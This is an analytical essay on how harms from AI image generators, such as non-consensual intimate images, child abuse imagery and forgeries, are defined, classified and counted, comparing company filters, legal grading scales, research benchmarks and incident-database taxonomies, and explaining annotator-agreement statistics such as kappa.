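# Classifying and Rating Harms from AI Image Generators So That Incidents Can Be Compared

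## What is being measured, and the terms it needs

AI image generators make pictures from written instructions. People have used them to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, child abuse imagery, forged documents, and photorealistic images of events that did not happen. The generators also produce demeaning stereotypes that nobody asked for. Companies, outside auditors, regulators and the maintainers of public incident databases all count these harms, but they use different rules, so their counts can seldom be compared.

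Suppose one auditor tests a generator and reports that 9% of its images are harmful, while a second auditor tests a rival product and reports 19%. A regulator can't conclude from these figures that the first product is safer, because the auditors may have meant different things by "harmful", used different prompts (the written instructions a generator works from), or divided by different totals.

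A gap of that size can appear with a single product. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on a set of pictures after removing everything an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe. They then generated 10,000 images with it and ran four safety classifiers on them. The strictest classifier flagged 19.3% of the images as unsafe and the most lenient 9.2%. The prompts made an even larger difference. About 1% of the images came out unsafe with ordinary prompts, compared with 18.3% with adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad output. However, all four classifiers ranked the three main models trained on the full-sized datasets in the same order. An auditor who applies one set of rules to two products may well learn which is worse, even if the percentage itself means little.

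The choice of total, or denominator, can change a figure even more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the company's image product, describes a test using prompts that OpenAI wrote to draw out forbidden images. With one of the product's two models, 1.09% of those prompts ended with a forbidden image on the user's screen, and the safeguards blocked another 21.9%. An auditor who counts only images that reach a user would report about 1%, while one who also counts blocked attempts would report about 23%. OpenAI warns that neither number estimates how often such requests arise in real use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the equivalent document for a Google product, lists safety policies and types of test but gives no rate of unsafe images, and refers readers to the parent model's card for more on safety.

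### Generators and editors

For several years most image generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt is left. Many newer generators are multimodal large language models, which process words and pictures in one system. Leng, Chu and colleagues found in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) that these handle abstract or complicated prompts much better than diffusion models do.

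An image editor takes a picture as well as an instruction and returns an altered picture, so a safety check has to look at both inputs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* that the uploaded picture may itself carry risk. A request to improve the image quality is harmless if the picture is a holiday snap but may not be if it shows violence, and nobody can tell which it is from the words alone.

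Photographs of real people raise a further difficulty. When a generator invents a scene from the words "a woman on a beach", there is normally no such woman. When a user uploads a neighbour's photograph and asks for changes, there is somebody in particular whom the result can hurt, and her consent matters. The finished picture does not show whether she gave it. Of two identical images, one may be a picture that she commissioned. The other may be a non-consensual intimate image, which means a sexual or nude depiction of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. (The line between inventing and editing is not perfectly clean, since some generators can draw a celebrity from the name alone.)

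The tools are also getting better at reproducing faces. Journalists who tried the updated ChatGPT image tool for Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that it preserved people's likeness much better than its predecessor. OpenAI says that without safeguards, the new version could produce more convincing deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications of real people, places or events. The company says it now examines the uploaded picture and the instruction together to catch malicious edits.

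### From hazard to incident

Much of the confusion in published counts comes from five words that people use loosely. One invented case can carry all of them.

A hazard is a source or situation that could cause harm but has not yet done so. Suppose a nurse's portrait appears on a hospital's website, and an image editor accepts photographs of strangers and can render the people in them nude. The editor is a hazard to the nurse even before any user has thought of her.

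A former patient uploads the portrait, and the editor produces a nude image of the woman in the portrait. The company's rules forbid sexual images of real people, so this is an output violation, which means a generated image that breaks a stated content rule. It is still an output violation regardless of what happens to the image afterward.

If a filter stops the image before it reaches the man's screen, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have led to harm but did not. Suppose instead that the filter fails, he sends the image to her colleagues, and she is humiliated, stops going to work and loses pay. That damage is the harm, and the whole event, including the editor's part in it, is the incident.

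These uses stay close to the definitions that Perset and Aranda drew up for the OECD in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). They define an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several listed kinds of harm. These include psychological damage, which they class as harm to health, and damage to a person's reputation, which they class as a breach of fundamental rights. They class near misses as hazards, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that some public databases count them as incidents.

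Suppose that in the nurse's case the man sees the image, saves it and shows nobody, and she never finds out. Someone who looks for injury, distress or lost pay will record a near miss. But the OECD list also includes violations of human rights, so someone who thinks that making the image in itself violated her rights will record an incident. Both readings are defensible, and two auditors who differ on this point will report different totals for any product that people use in private.

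Violations and harms can each occur without the other. A generated nude figure who resembles no real person can break a company's rule and hurt no one. A forged invoice made with an image generator can cost a small business its savings, yet a nudity or violence filter would not detect it. The number of output violations is therefore a poor proxy for the number of harms, though violations are much easier to count.

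### What a usable taxonomy needs

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. Coding is assigning a case under those rules, and an annotator is whoever does it, usually a person but increasingly a model. The resulting counts are meaningful only if the categories have clear boundaries, cover the whole field, and stay the same over time.

Comparing incidents first requires knowing what each category covers. The classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used for most of their results has separate categories for sexual content and nudity, while OpenAI's results have a single row called "Sexual". An artistic nude clearly belongs under nudity in the first scheme, but it may or may not count as "Sexual" in the second, so the two "sexual" figures measure different things.

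Coverage is harder, because any scheme can achieve it on paper by adding an "other" category. OpenAI's "other" category contains religious satire, attempts to trick the safeguards, and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Many readers of such a report would most like to see those depictions reported separately. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be very informative.

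A scheme can also miss a kind of harm entirely. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied images that may look innocuous but are dangerous for what they enable, such as a forged record or a cheerful poster with bad medical advice. It tested five dedicated safety detectors on 500 such images, all of which human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. The best detector caught 44% of them and the worst caught 1.6%.

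In that study, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of questioning the same general-purpose model. When they asked it to apply a broad safety policy, it caught 49.8% of the harmful images. When they asked it to check separately whether an image served each of five harmful functions, it caught 80.4%. Neither approach raised a false alarm on 200 harmless images. The researchers had built the test around the same five functions, so the gain is likely to be smaller elsewhere. Still, annotators tend to miss categories that nobody has written down.

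A taxonomy needs new categories to cover new kinds of harm, but each revision breaks the comparison with earlier years. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy built on types of technology before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". OpenAI reports that it has moved from matching images against a taxonomy towards judging real harmful outcomes. That may well be an improvement, but figures from before and after the change will not form one series. OpenAI makes a comparison possible within its own report by running the previous version of the product through the same test, where it scored 1.64%.

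### Validity and reliability

Any measurement of this sort should be judged on its validity and reliability. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users want to know. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when the same annotator or a different one repeats it. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Leng and colleagues investigated why diffusion models scored as safer than multimodal language models, and noticed that the diffusion models often returned damaged images (black patches, meaningless pixels or illegible text). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80% of the time when given 50 complicated prompts from an internet message board. The rate was still 75.5% when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be harmless, so a safeguard was not causing the damage. An automatic classifier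 labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from the original unsafe prompts as safe. With prompts in Chinese, both diffusion models in the main comparison got a perfect safety score because they could not follow the instructions.

The classifier was consistent, but whether its score is valid depends on what one wants to know. Garbled images are safe, so the score is valid for estimating how many harmful pictures the model will show people this year. It is worthless for judging whether the model's makers built in restraint, and it will get worse as soon as the model can follow prompts.

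Detectors can also agree with each other and still miss harm. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, collected 2,400 generated images of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism. Two leading safety detectors rated every image safe. Disability experts, using guidelines that the researchers had checked with advocacy organisations, found that 32.2% of the first group of images and 37.5% of the second broke the guidelines, for instance by giving a blind person a blindfold or drawing an adult with dwarfism as a child. The guidelines also count it as a harm when an image leaves out the person with dwarfism whom the prompt asked for, which some would call a failure to follow instructions instead. That disagreement is about what "harm" should mean, and agreement between detectors cannot settle it.

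### Kappa, and what rare harms do to it

Reliability has the advantage that one can put a number on it. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of cases to which two annotators give the same code. It flatters them, because two people who labelled images by tossing coins would still agree half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

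A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To calculate chance agreement, one multiplies the rates at which the two annotators use each label, then adds the products for all the labels.

In each of two hypothetical sets of 100 images, two annotators agree on 90 images and disagree on 10. Each annotator labels 5 of the 10 disputed images harmful.

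| | Common harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say harmful | 45 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With the common harm, each annotator calls 50 images harmful and 50 harmless. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. With the rare harm, each annotator calls 10 images harmful and 90 harmless. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

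When nearly everything is harmless, two annotators who say "harmless" almost by habit will agree most of the time. Chance alone would produce 50 disagreements in the first set but only 18 in the second. Each set has 10 actual disagreements, which is a fifth of the number expected by chance in the first set and more than half in the second.

Researchers sometimes treat this as a defect of kappa. Xu and colleagues call the statistic misleading for rare categories. In their example, three experts coded 100 images for incorrect use of walking sticks by blind people. Raw agreement averaged 96%, but kappa was 0.00. Exactly these figures would result if, for instance, one expert marked six images and the other two marked none. Whenever one annotator in a pair never uses a label, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero however high the raw agreement. For portrayals of adults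 with dwarfism as children, the experts had 97.3% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.22.

The low number does reflect a real problem, though. In the rare-harm set, at least one annotator called 15 images harmful, but the two agreed on only 5 of them. In the common-harm set, they agreed on 45 of 55. The weak agreement on the rare harm matters to anyone who wants to use the codes to find harmful images, and 90% raw agreement would hide it. Xu and colleagues therefore also report positive specific agreement, which is twice the number of images that both annotators marked as harmful, divided by the total number of harmful marks they made. It is 0.90 for the common harm and 0.50 for the rare one.

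Kappa is more sensitive to a single disagreement when harm is rare. If the annotators resolve one of their 10 disagreements by both calling the image harmful, kappa rises from 0.80 to 0.82 in the common-harm set and from 0.44 to 0.52 in the rare-harm set.

The worst outputs of image generators ought to be rare in ordinary use, so researchers who draw a random sample of real output should expect a low kappa. Equally careful annotators will get a higher kappa on a sample chosen to include many harmful images. Two published kappas are comparable only if the harm was about equally common in both samples, so papers should report the raw counts with each kappa.

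Two other statistics are also common. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of annotators, missing codes, and ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings, such as severity from 1 to 5, and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Both can fall when the cases are very similar, for the same reason kappa does.

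### Four ways to classify, and where they part

There are four broad views on how to classify these harms. Company policies and automatic detectors mostly sort images by what they show, which is convenient because it requires only the image. Others would start with the people affected. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a study of speech generators, criticizes existing taxonomies for recording the harm but not who suffered it or who was responsible. Those details are central to the nurse's case, since she never used the product.

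Another proposal borrows from medicine, where drug-safety staff have long coded adverse events. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Some researchers doubt that many of these images have one correct label, and would publish the spread of judgements so that readers can see the disagreement.

Different ways of classifying harms produce different counts. If a man makes forty altered pictures of the same woman, someone sorting by content would count forty cases, while someone sorting by victim would count one. This became a practical question after xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real people in 2026. It is also not obvious that trained coders using the same written rules will assign the same codes, or that one severity scale can cover both a humiliating picture and a forged medical record. Even if every company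 adopted the same categories, their reports might not be comparable, because each company would still choose its own prompts and denominator.

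## Classifying images by what they show

An annotator who sorts images by content needs only the image and a written rule. This makes the method practical for an auditor testing a generator, who has thousands of outputs and no victims to interview, and for a platform deciding whether to host an upload, which usually knows nothing about the image's history. Nobody has to trace the woman in a picture, or ask her painful questions, before counting it. A model can apply the rule to millions of images, and an auditor can apply the same rule to every company's generator.

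English criminal law has long relied on this approach for child abuse images. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, a court decides whether a photograph of a child is indecent by looking at the photograph, and the photographer's motive is irrelevant. Once three separate police forces have given an image the same grade, a national database stores that grade, and software applies it whenever the same file turns up on another suspect's device. This saves officers time and spares them the distress of looking at the image again.

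The saving depends on the same file turning up more than once, though. The software recognises files by their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, and a newly generated image has a hash that isn't in any database. At a summit held by INHOPE (2025), the international association of hotlines that handle reports of child abuse images, panellists said that hash matching works poorly on new material and that finding it requires AI classifiers. The case for content coding for image generators therefore depends mostly on how good the rules and the classifiers are.

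### Where the boundaries fall

Microsoft supplies a content filter to companies that build on its AI services. The filter sorts images into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. *Public Preview*, Microsoft's announcement of its Azure AI Content Safety service, numbers these levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. The numbers only rank images within a category, so a 4 for violence isn't necessarily as bad as a 4 for sexual content.

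Each customer chooses the level at which the filter starts blocking, or turns a category off. Two companies can therefore both report that they use Microsoft's filter and yet block quite different images. (The documentation calls the low threshold the "least restrictive" setting. This seems to be a mistake, since that setting flags everything graded low or higher.)

OpenAI's rules focus more on how people use its products than on what the pictures show. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit uses including harassment, illicit activities, weapons procurement, and "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". A copy of the policy on Practice Source also forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

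Researchers tend to write narrower definitions. *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) used only two categories, "sexually explicit", which covers sexual acts and sexualised nudity, and "violent", which covers realistic violence, including blood and displays of force. Zhu and colleagues instead sorted the requests in FVH-Bench by subject, such as financial fraud or self-harm, and by the harmful function the image would serve.

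The table applies the wording of each scheme to five hypothetical images.

| Image | Microsoft | Hao and colleagues | OpenAI | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure in a painting | Sexual, low or medium | Sexual only if suggestive | Depends on consent, if the figure is a real person | Harmful only if it serves a harmful function |
| Cartoon fight | Violence, low | Not violent, because not realistic | Depends on use, such as threats | Harmful only if it serves a harmful function |
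| Rifle on display | Violence, low | Not violent | Depends on use, such as buying weapons | Harmful only if it serves a harmful function |
| Nude image of a real woman in a neutral pose, made without her consent | Possibly safe | Sexual only if suggestive | Forbidden | Harmful if it serves, for instance, to harass her |
| Forged bank statement | No category | No category | Forbidden as an illicit activity | Evidence fabrication, financial fraud |

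The row for the nude image of the nurse, a real woman, is the most worrying. Microsoft's definitions for images rate "non-sexual nudity" as safe, so a literal reading would allow the image if she were simply standing, but OpenAI's policy forbids it whatever the pose.

Some of Microsoft's boundaries are hard to apply even within one category. "Nudity in artwork" is graded low but "soft nudity in artwork" is graded medium, the reverse of what the wording suggests. The flags of terrorist groups appear at both the low and high levels for violence. Stereotypes and images from a campaign against hate speech are both graded low for hate, so an auditor who counted everything graded low or above as hateful would include some anti-racist posters.

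Companies also change what they allow. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reported that OpenAI significantly relaxed its restrictions on public figures and on potentially violent or offensive pictures when it launched a new image generator. But OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this rule covers brightening a friend's holiday photo without asking. An auditor who counted violations of it would find a huge number, nearly all of them harmless.

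### The UK's Categories A to C

The most established content scale covers only child sexual abuse images. It comes from the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds such material online and works to get it removed, sets out the definitions in *Analysis by severity*. Category A images involve penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism. Category B images involve non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers all other indecent images. In law a child is anyone under 18.

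This scale covers an AI-generated image if it would look like a photograph when printed. Cartoons and other plainly artificial images fall under a separate law on "prohibited" images. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes an offender whose pictures looked too much like cartoons to count as photographs. Two pictures of the same act can therefore be counted in different totals because one looks more like a photograph. As generators improve, more images will qualify for the scale even if users' requests stay the same.

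The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of the 3,443 videos, 65% were in Category A, compared with 43% of criminal videos that were not AI-generated. For still images, the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the corresponding Category A shares as 23% and 15%. The last row of this table combines the two formats, using the foundation's totals for each.

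| Share in Category A, 2025 | AI-generated | Not AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 65% | 43% |
| Still images | 23% | 15% |
| Both together | about 41% | about 18% |

Within each format, Category A is about one and a half times as common in the AI material. In the combined figures it is more than twice as common, because videos, which are more often in Category A, make up 43% of the AI items but only 12% of the others. A single figure for "AI content" therefore partly reflects the share of videos. AI stills are also more often in Category C, at the other end of the scale (64% compared with 50%).

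A similar problem affects the trend. The total rose by 14% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036, and subtraction then implies that the number of stills fell by about a third. The foundation suggests that people making this material may have switched from stills to video as open-source video models became available. (The same page compares AI videos with non-AI images, at 65% and 46%. The labels are probably mixed up, since the foundation's page on images puts only 15% of non-AI images in Category A.)

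The AI and non-AI material can be compared because the same analysts graded both by the same definitions. But the analysts can't reliably tell which images are AI-generated. They record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so some of the most realistic AI material is probably counted as non-AI. Sometimes they know that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never took place.

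The figures also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. All 8,029 items came from just 491 reports, and some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child. The 65% therefore describes only the videos the foundation found and may be a poor estimate for all AI abuse videos.

### Sharing labels across countries

Categories A to C are tied to one country's law. AI-generated abuse imagery, for example, is illegal in only some EU member states. A hotline that receives a British report can't assume that a Category C image is illegal where the server is.

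INHOPE's Universal Classification Schema is a set of labels and definitions for describing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification* explains how a working group studied laws around the world, identified the features those laws refer to, and turned them into labels. Safe Online funded the project, and INHOPE released the labels in March 2023.

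Under the scheme, analysts only describe an image and don't have to decide whether it is illegal everywhere. The next step planned in INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema* (March 2024) was to build a dataset with every possible combination of labels. Each hotline would classify these examples under its own national law. Software could then look up any newly labelled image and report its legal status in each country. If a law changed, the hotline could revise its legal classifications without changing the original labels.

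The same approach could work for image generators. An auditor could record that a picture shows nudity and a recognisable face but no sexual act, and each company or regulator could then work out whether the picture breaks its rules.

Adoption is still modest. Abby Roberts, who manages the INHOPE project, told Safe Online that a standard method "isn't useful unless everyone is using it". By late 2025, INHOPE had received 500 requests for access and trained 65 professionals, and over 30 organisations were using the labels. INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema* had already announced a revision with refined labels and clearer definitions. In April 2026, INHOPE (2026) added support for the labels to the platform on which its 58 members exchange reports. Using them is optional, and hotlines can keep their national systems. INHOPE's announcement doesn't mention the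 automatic legal assessment. Many technology companies use a separate voluntary system from the Tech Coalition, an industry body.

### What the image leaves out

Some of the facts that people most want to know about an image are not in it, and consent is the clearest example. Microsoft's highest level for sexual content includes voyeurism and certain acts without consent, so applying it can require information that classifying images by what they show doesn't provide.

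Which law applies to an image can depend on who it shows. In the United States, federal prosecutors can use the laws on child sexual abuse material if an AI-generated image depicts a real child. If it doesn't, they have to rely on obscenity law, as the Internet Watch Foundation explains. An annotator who doesn't recognize the child can't tell from the image alone which law applies.

Age is easier to classify in one respect, because a generated child who resembles no real person has only an apparent age. Real people in photographs can look older or younger than they are, and institutions settle doubtful cases in different ways. In an English court, the jury decides without expert evidence. Google has worked with the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health on clinical guidelines about puberty to help its reviewers. A court and a company could easily reach different answers about the same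 photograph.

Intent matters most at the mild end of the scale. Under the prosecutors' guidance, motive is irrelevant to whether an image is indecent. But the Home Office's *Criminal investigations* (2025), guidance for immigration investigators, says that Category C can include family photographs, and that the accused person's intentions are usually relevant there because such images aren't necessarily sexual. Most of the AI-generated stills are also in Category C. The foundation describes these as sexually posed, so few are likely to be innocent snapshots, but tools that edit real family photos will produce ambiguous cases more often.

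Classifying an image by what it shows cannot account for how people later use it. A realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs may be satire on the day someone makes it and fake news a week later, when a stranger reposts the same image without the caption.

### Images that look harmless

Zhu and colleagues built FVH-Bench to study this last sort of harm, which they call functional visual harm. An image may help someone carry out a harmful act, serve as false evidence, imitate an app or website, look as if it came from an official body, or make harmful content more persuasive.

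AI agents produced 750 candidate requests. The final set of 669 included only requests that at least four out of five human reviewers had approved. The researchers then sent these to 11 image generators, which on average refused only 2.45% of them. Three AI models scored the resulting images from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.46 for how fully an image delivered the harmful content and about 3.9 for how usable it would be for the harmful purpose.

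OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused more requests than any other generator (5.38%), but its images had the highest scores on both measures of harm. An auditor could therefore rank it as the safest or the worst of the 11 products, depending on whether they compared refusals or the harmfulness of the images. Generators that followed the prompts more closely generally scored higher for harm (rank correlation 0.96), as expected when every prompt asked for something harmful.

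Five people compared 100 images with text versions of the same material and, on average, rated the images as more helpful for all five harmful functions. The gaps were largest for false evidence and imitation interfaces.

Checking for each harmful function separately worked even better with GPT-5.4 than with the model described earlier. GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% of the harmful images without seeing the prompts, compared with 62.6% under a general safety policy, and again raised no false alarms on the harmless images. Most of these harms were therefore visible to a model told what to look for, even though the dedicated safety detectors did poorly on the same images. FVH-Bench is strong evidence against short lists of categories such as sex, violence and hate, but much weaker evidence against judging images by themselves.

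Context can still help a great deal. Llama Guard 4, one of the dedicated detectors, caught 14.6% of the harmful images when it was given only the image and 43% when it was also given the prompt. The benchmark doesn't cover the harder case of a picture that is harmful in one setting and harmless in another, such as a forged bank statement that might be a prop for a film. The reviewers approved only requests with a clear harmful objective, and the harmless images in the detector test were different pictures from the harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues also point out that they measured apparent support for harm, not whether anyone would actually come to harm.

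### Judging an image against the request

If the prompt is available, reviewers can check whether the generator added harm that the user didn't request, which Hao and colleagues call harm amplification. In one of their examples, a request for a photograph of a model walking along a beach produced a picture that they classed as sexually explicit. They tested older generators, including DALL-E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, so their rates are weak evidence about current products, but the idea is still useful.

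They define harm amplification as occurring when

H(i) > H(t) + τ

where H(i) is the harm level of the image alone, H(t) is the harm level of the text prompt alone, and τ is a margin that each product team chooses. A mild prompt that leads to a graphic image meets the condition. A graphic prompt that leads to an equally graphic image does not.

The simplest way to measure whether an image is more harmful than its prompt is to score the two with separate classifiers, sort both sets of scores into the same five levels, and flag any image at a higher level than its prompt. This works only if each level means the same thing for both classifiers. If it doesn't, one can compare an image with others from similarly harmful prompts and flag it if its score is above roughly the 95th percentile for that group. Hao and colleagues calculated these thresholds from about 497,000 prompts, with four images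 for each. They also tried a less resource-intensive method without safety classifiers. It uses CLIP, a model that represents words and pictures in one mathematical space, to measure whether the image is closer than the prompt to a list of harmful words.

They tested all three methods on 1,125 pairs of prompts and images that human raters had judged. The five-level method did best overall. For sexual content, 91% of the pairs it flagged were real cases of amplification, and it found 95% of all such cases. For violence, the figures were only 71% and 55%.

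Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels may be part of the problem with violence. They counted a pair as amplified if a larger share of raters objected to the image than to the prompt. With five raters, four objections to the image and three to the prompt were enough, so one rater changing their answer could reverse the label.

In the same data, generators added sexual content significantly more often to pictures of women than to pictures of men, while there was no significant difference for violence. Researchers could not have told from a count of sexual images alone whether users or generators were responsible for the sexual content.

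Amplification can't replace content coding, though. In the nurse's case, the man wanted a nude picture and the editor made one, so the amplification was zero. A product that carried out every abusive request would get a perfect score. Measuring amplification also requires the prompt, which outsiders rarely have. And since each team sets its own margin τ, two companies' amplification rates won't be comparable unless they agree on its value.

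### Content as one field among several

Defenders of content coding can accept nearly all of these objections and still hold that every record should include what the image shows, alongside other facts. British prosecutors already group images by category, but they also bring separate counts for different types of offence and note how many of the images are moving. Sentences depend on what the offender did as well as what the image shows. The law firm JD Spicer Zeb gives a starting point of six years in prison for producing an artificial image of penetrative activity, and one year for possessing a Category A image. INHOPE's *The Global Standard project* likewise aimed to separate the minimum information needed to assess illegality from further detail about content and context.

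This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it creates a practical difficulty.

An annotator can fill in the content field for every image. The fields for identity, consent, the original request and later use will often be blank, because filling them in requires a prompt log, a complaint or a conversation with the person in the picture. For the nurse's image, an outside auditor might record only nudity in a neutral pose. A blank consent field doesn't mean she agreed, and counting blanks as consent will understate the harm to people like her.

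## Classifying incidents by who was harmed and how

Filling in those blank fields requires finding out what happened to the person in the picture. Researchers who classify by victim start by finding this out. They code the event that hurt somebody and treat the image as one piece of evidence about it.

Whether a picture harms someone can depend on who made it and who saw it. A realistic picture of a man asleep on a pavement beside an empty bottle may show an actor who commissioned it for a theatre poster. The man's friends may have made it for his birthday and shown it to nobody else. Or a colleague who wants the same promotion may have made it and sent it to their boss, in which case he could lose the promotion. An annotator who has only the picture must give all three cases the same code, and most content rules would class the picture as harmless.

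The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave out clearly labelled satire unless there is evidence of deception or harm. A fake video of a candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint is an incident.

Even who is identifiable in a picture can depend on the viewer. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes a lawsuit against the rapper Cardi B by a man who said that her album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. The court left it to the jury to decide whether viewers could identify him. His friends might recognize him from the tattoos, though a hired annotator would not.

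The victim is also often someone other than the user, so a company can count every prompt it refused and every image it delivered and still not know that a nurse shown in one of those images has stopped going to work because of it.

### Taxonomies made for image generators

Researchers have built several taxonomies for image generators, and each divides the field on a different principle.

Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed the literature and listed 22 types of risk. They group these by kind of problem into discrimination and exclusion (nine types), harmful misuse (six), and misinformation and disinformation (seven), then name the stakeholders and the harm for each type. The six stakeholder groups are developers, users, regulators, the people who made the training images, the people who appear in those images, and "affected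 parties", people whom the output influences. For fraud and scams, for instance, they list users and affected parties as the stakeholders, and emotional harm and financial loss as the harms.

The nurse is hard to classify under this scheme. Bird and colleagues define "data subjects" as people in the training images, but they also use the term for people in fake sexual images, and her portrait may not have been in any training set. A fake nude of her would also fit two of the 22 types, sexual images and likeness reproduction, which are under different headings.

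Bird and colleagues also noted whether researchers had studied each risk empirically or only predicted it. For seven of the 22 risks, including fraud, they cited no empirical work. Their typology is therefore partly a list of what people feared in 2023, and a risk's inclusion doesn't show that anyone had been harmed.

Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Situating the social issues of image generation models*, ask whether each issue arises in acquiring the data, designing the model, deploying it, or using the images. They combine these four phases with seven clusters of issues: data, intellectual property, bias, privacy, and effects on the informational, cultural and natural environments. Thinking in phases reveals loops. For example, a biased picture that someone publishes online can end up in the training data for the next model.

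This classification would help an engineer decide where to intervene, but it is a poor way to count victims. Katirai and colleagues put non-consensual intimate images and child abuse imagery in the informational environment cluster, next to fake news, though they acknowledge that this cluster overlaps significantly with privacy.

Bariach and colleagues cover less ground, since they deal only with generated pictures of identifiable people. They sort by the nature of the harm and deliberately ignore the means, so impersonation is not a category. It can damage a reputation or help a blackmailer, and they would code those results separately. Their seven categories are:

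- reputational harm, which can lead to financial and political harm
- sexual harm
- child sexual abuse imagery
- security harm, such as extortion and fraud
- representational harm, such as misrepresenting someone's culture
- misinformation and the erosion of trust in images
- "illocutionary" harm, in which a fake forces its victim to speak, either to deny it in public or to plead with platforms to take it down.

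They also ask whether a harm begins when someone makes the picture or only when someone shares it. A picture can damage a person's reputation only if other people see it, but they argue that using a person's sexual identity for one's own gratification infringes her privacy even if nobody else ever sees the result. Their argument supports recording an incident in the nurse's case even if the man shows nobody the picture.

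Incidents can also be classified by how the person's face got into the picture. A model that can draw a celebrity from her name alone learned her face in training, so its developer may be able to protect her, for example by removing her pictures from the training data. Removing them would not protect her from a "nudify" app, which takes the face from an uploaded photograph.

### Taxonomies for AI incidents in general

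Most public incident records use broader schemes that also cover self-driving cars and welfare algorithms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published one of the best known. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database, not all of its incidents meet this test.

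CSET's main distinction is between tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, is material, and a third party can verify it. Intangible harm includes distress, a damaged reputation and lost privacy. Hoffmann and Frase separate the two because people agree more readily about tangible harm. For example, when an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, some people would have called it an inconvenience and others a source of real distress.

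The second split is between harm that happened (a "harm event") and harm that reasonably could have happened (a "harm issue"). Near misses are the harm issues in which the danger was imminent.

CSET expects users to adapt this framework, but its own adaptation for the AI Incident Database has a serious gap for anyone studying image generators. It covers only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase describe deepfake pornography as a harm to reputation and psychological health, but their adaptation has no category for either, though a coder could still record a rights violation. It also does not distinguish intangible harms that happened from those that might happen, because news reports seldom give enough detail. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from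 the AI Incident Database* (2024), 214 incidents had been coded under this scheme.

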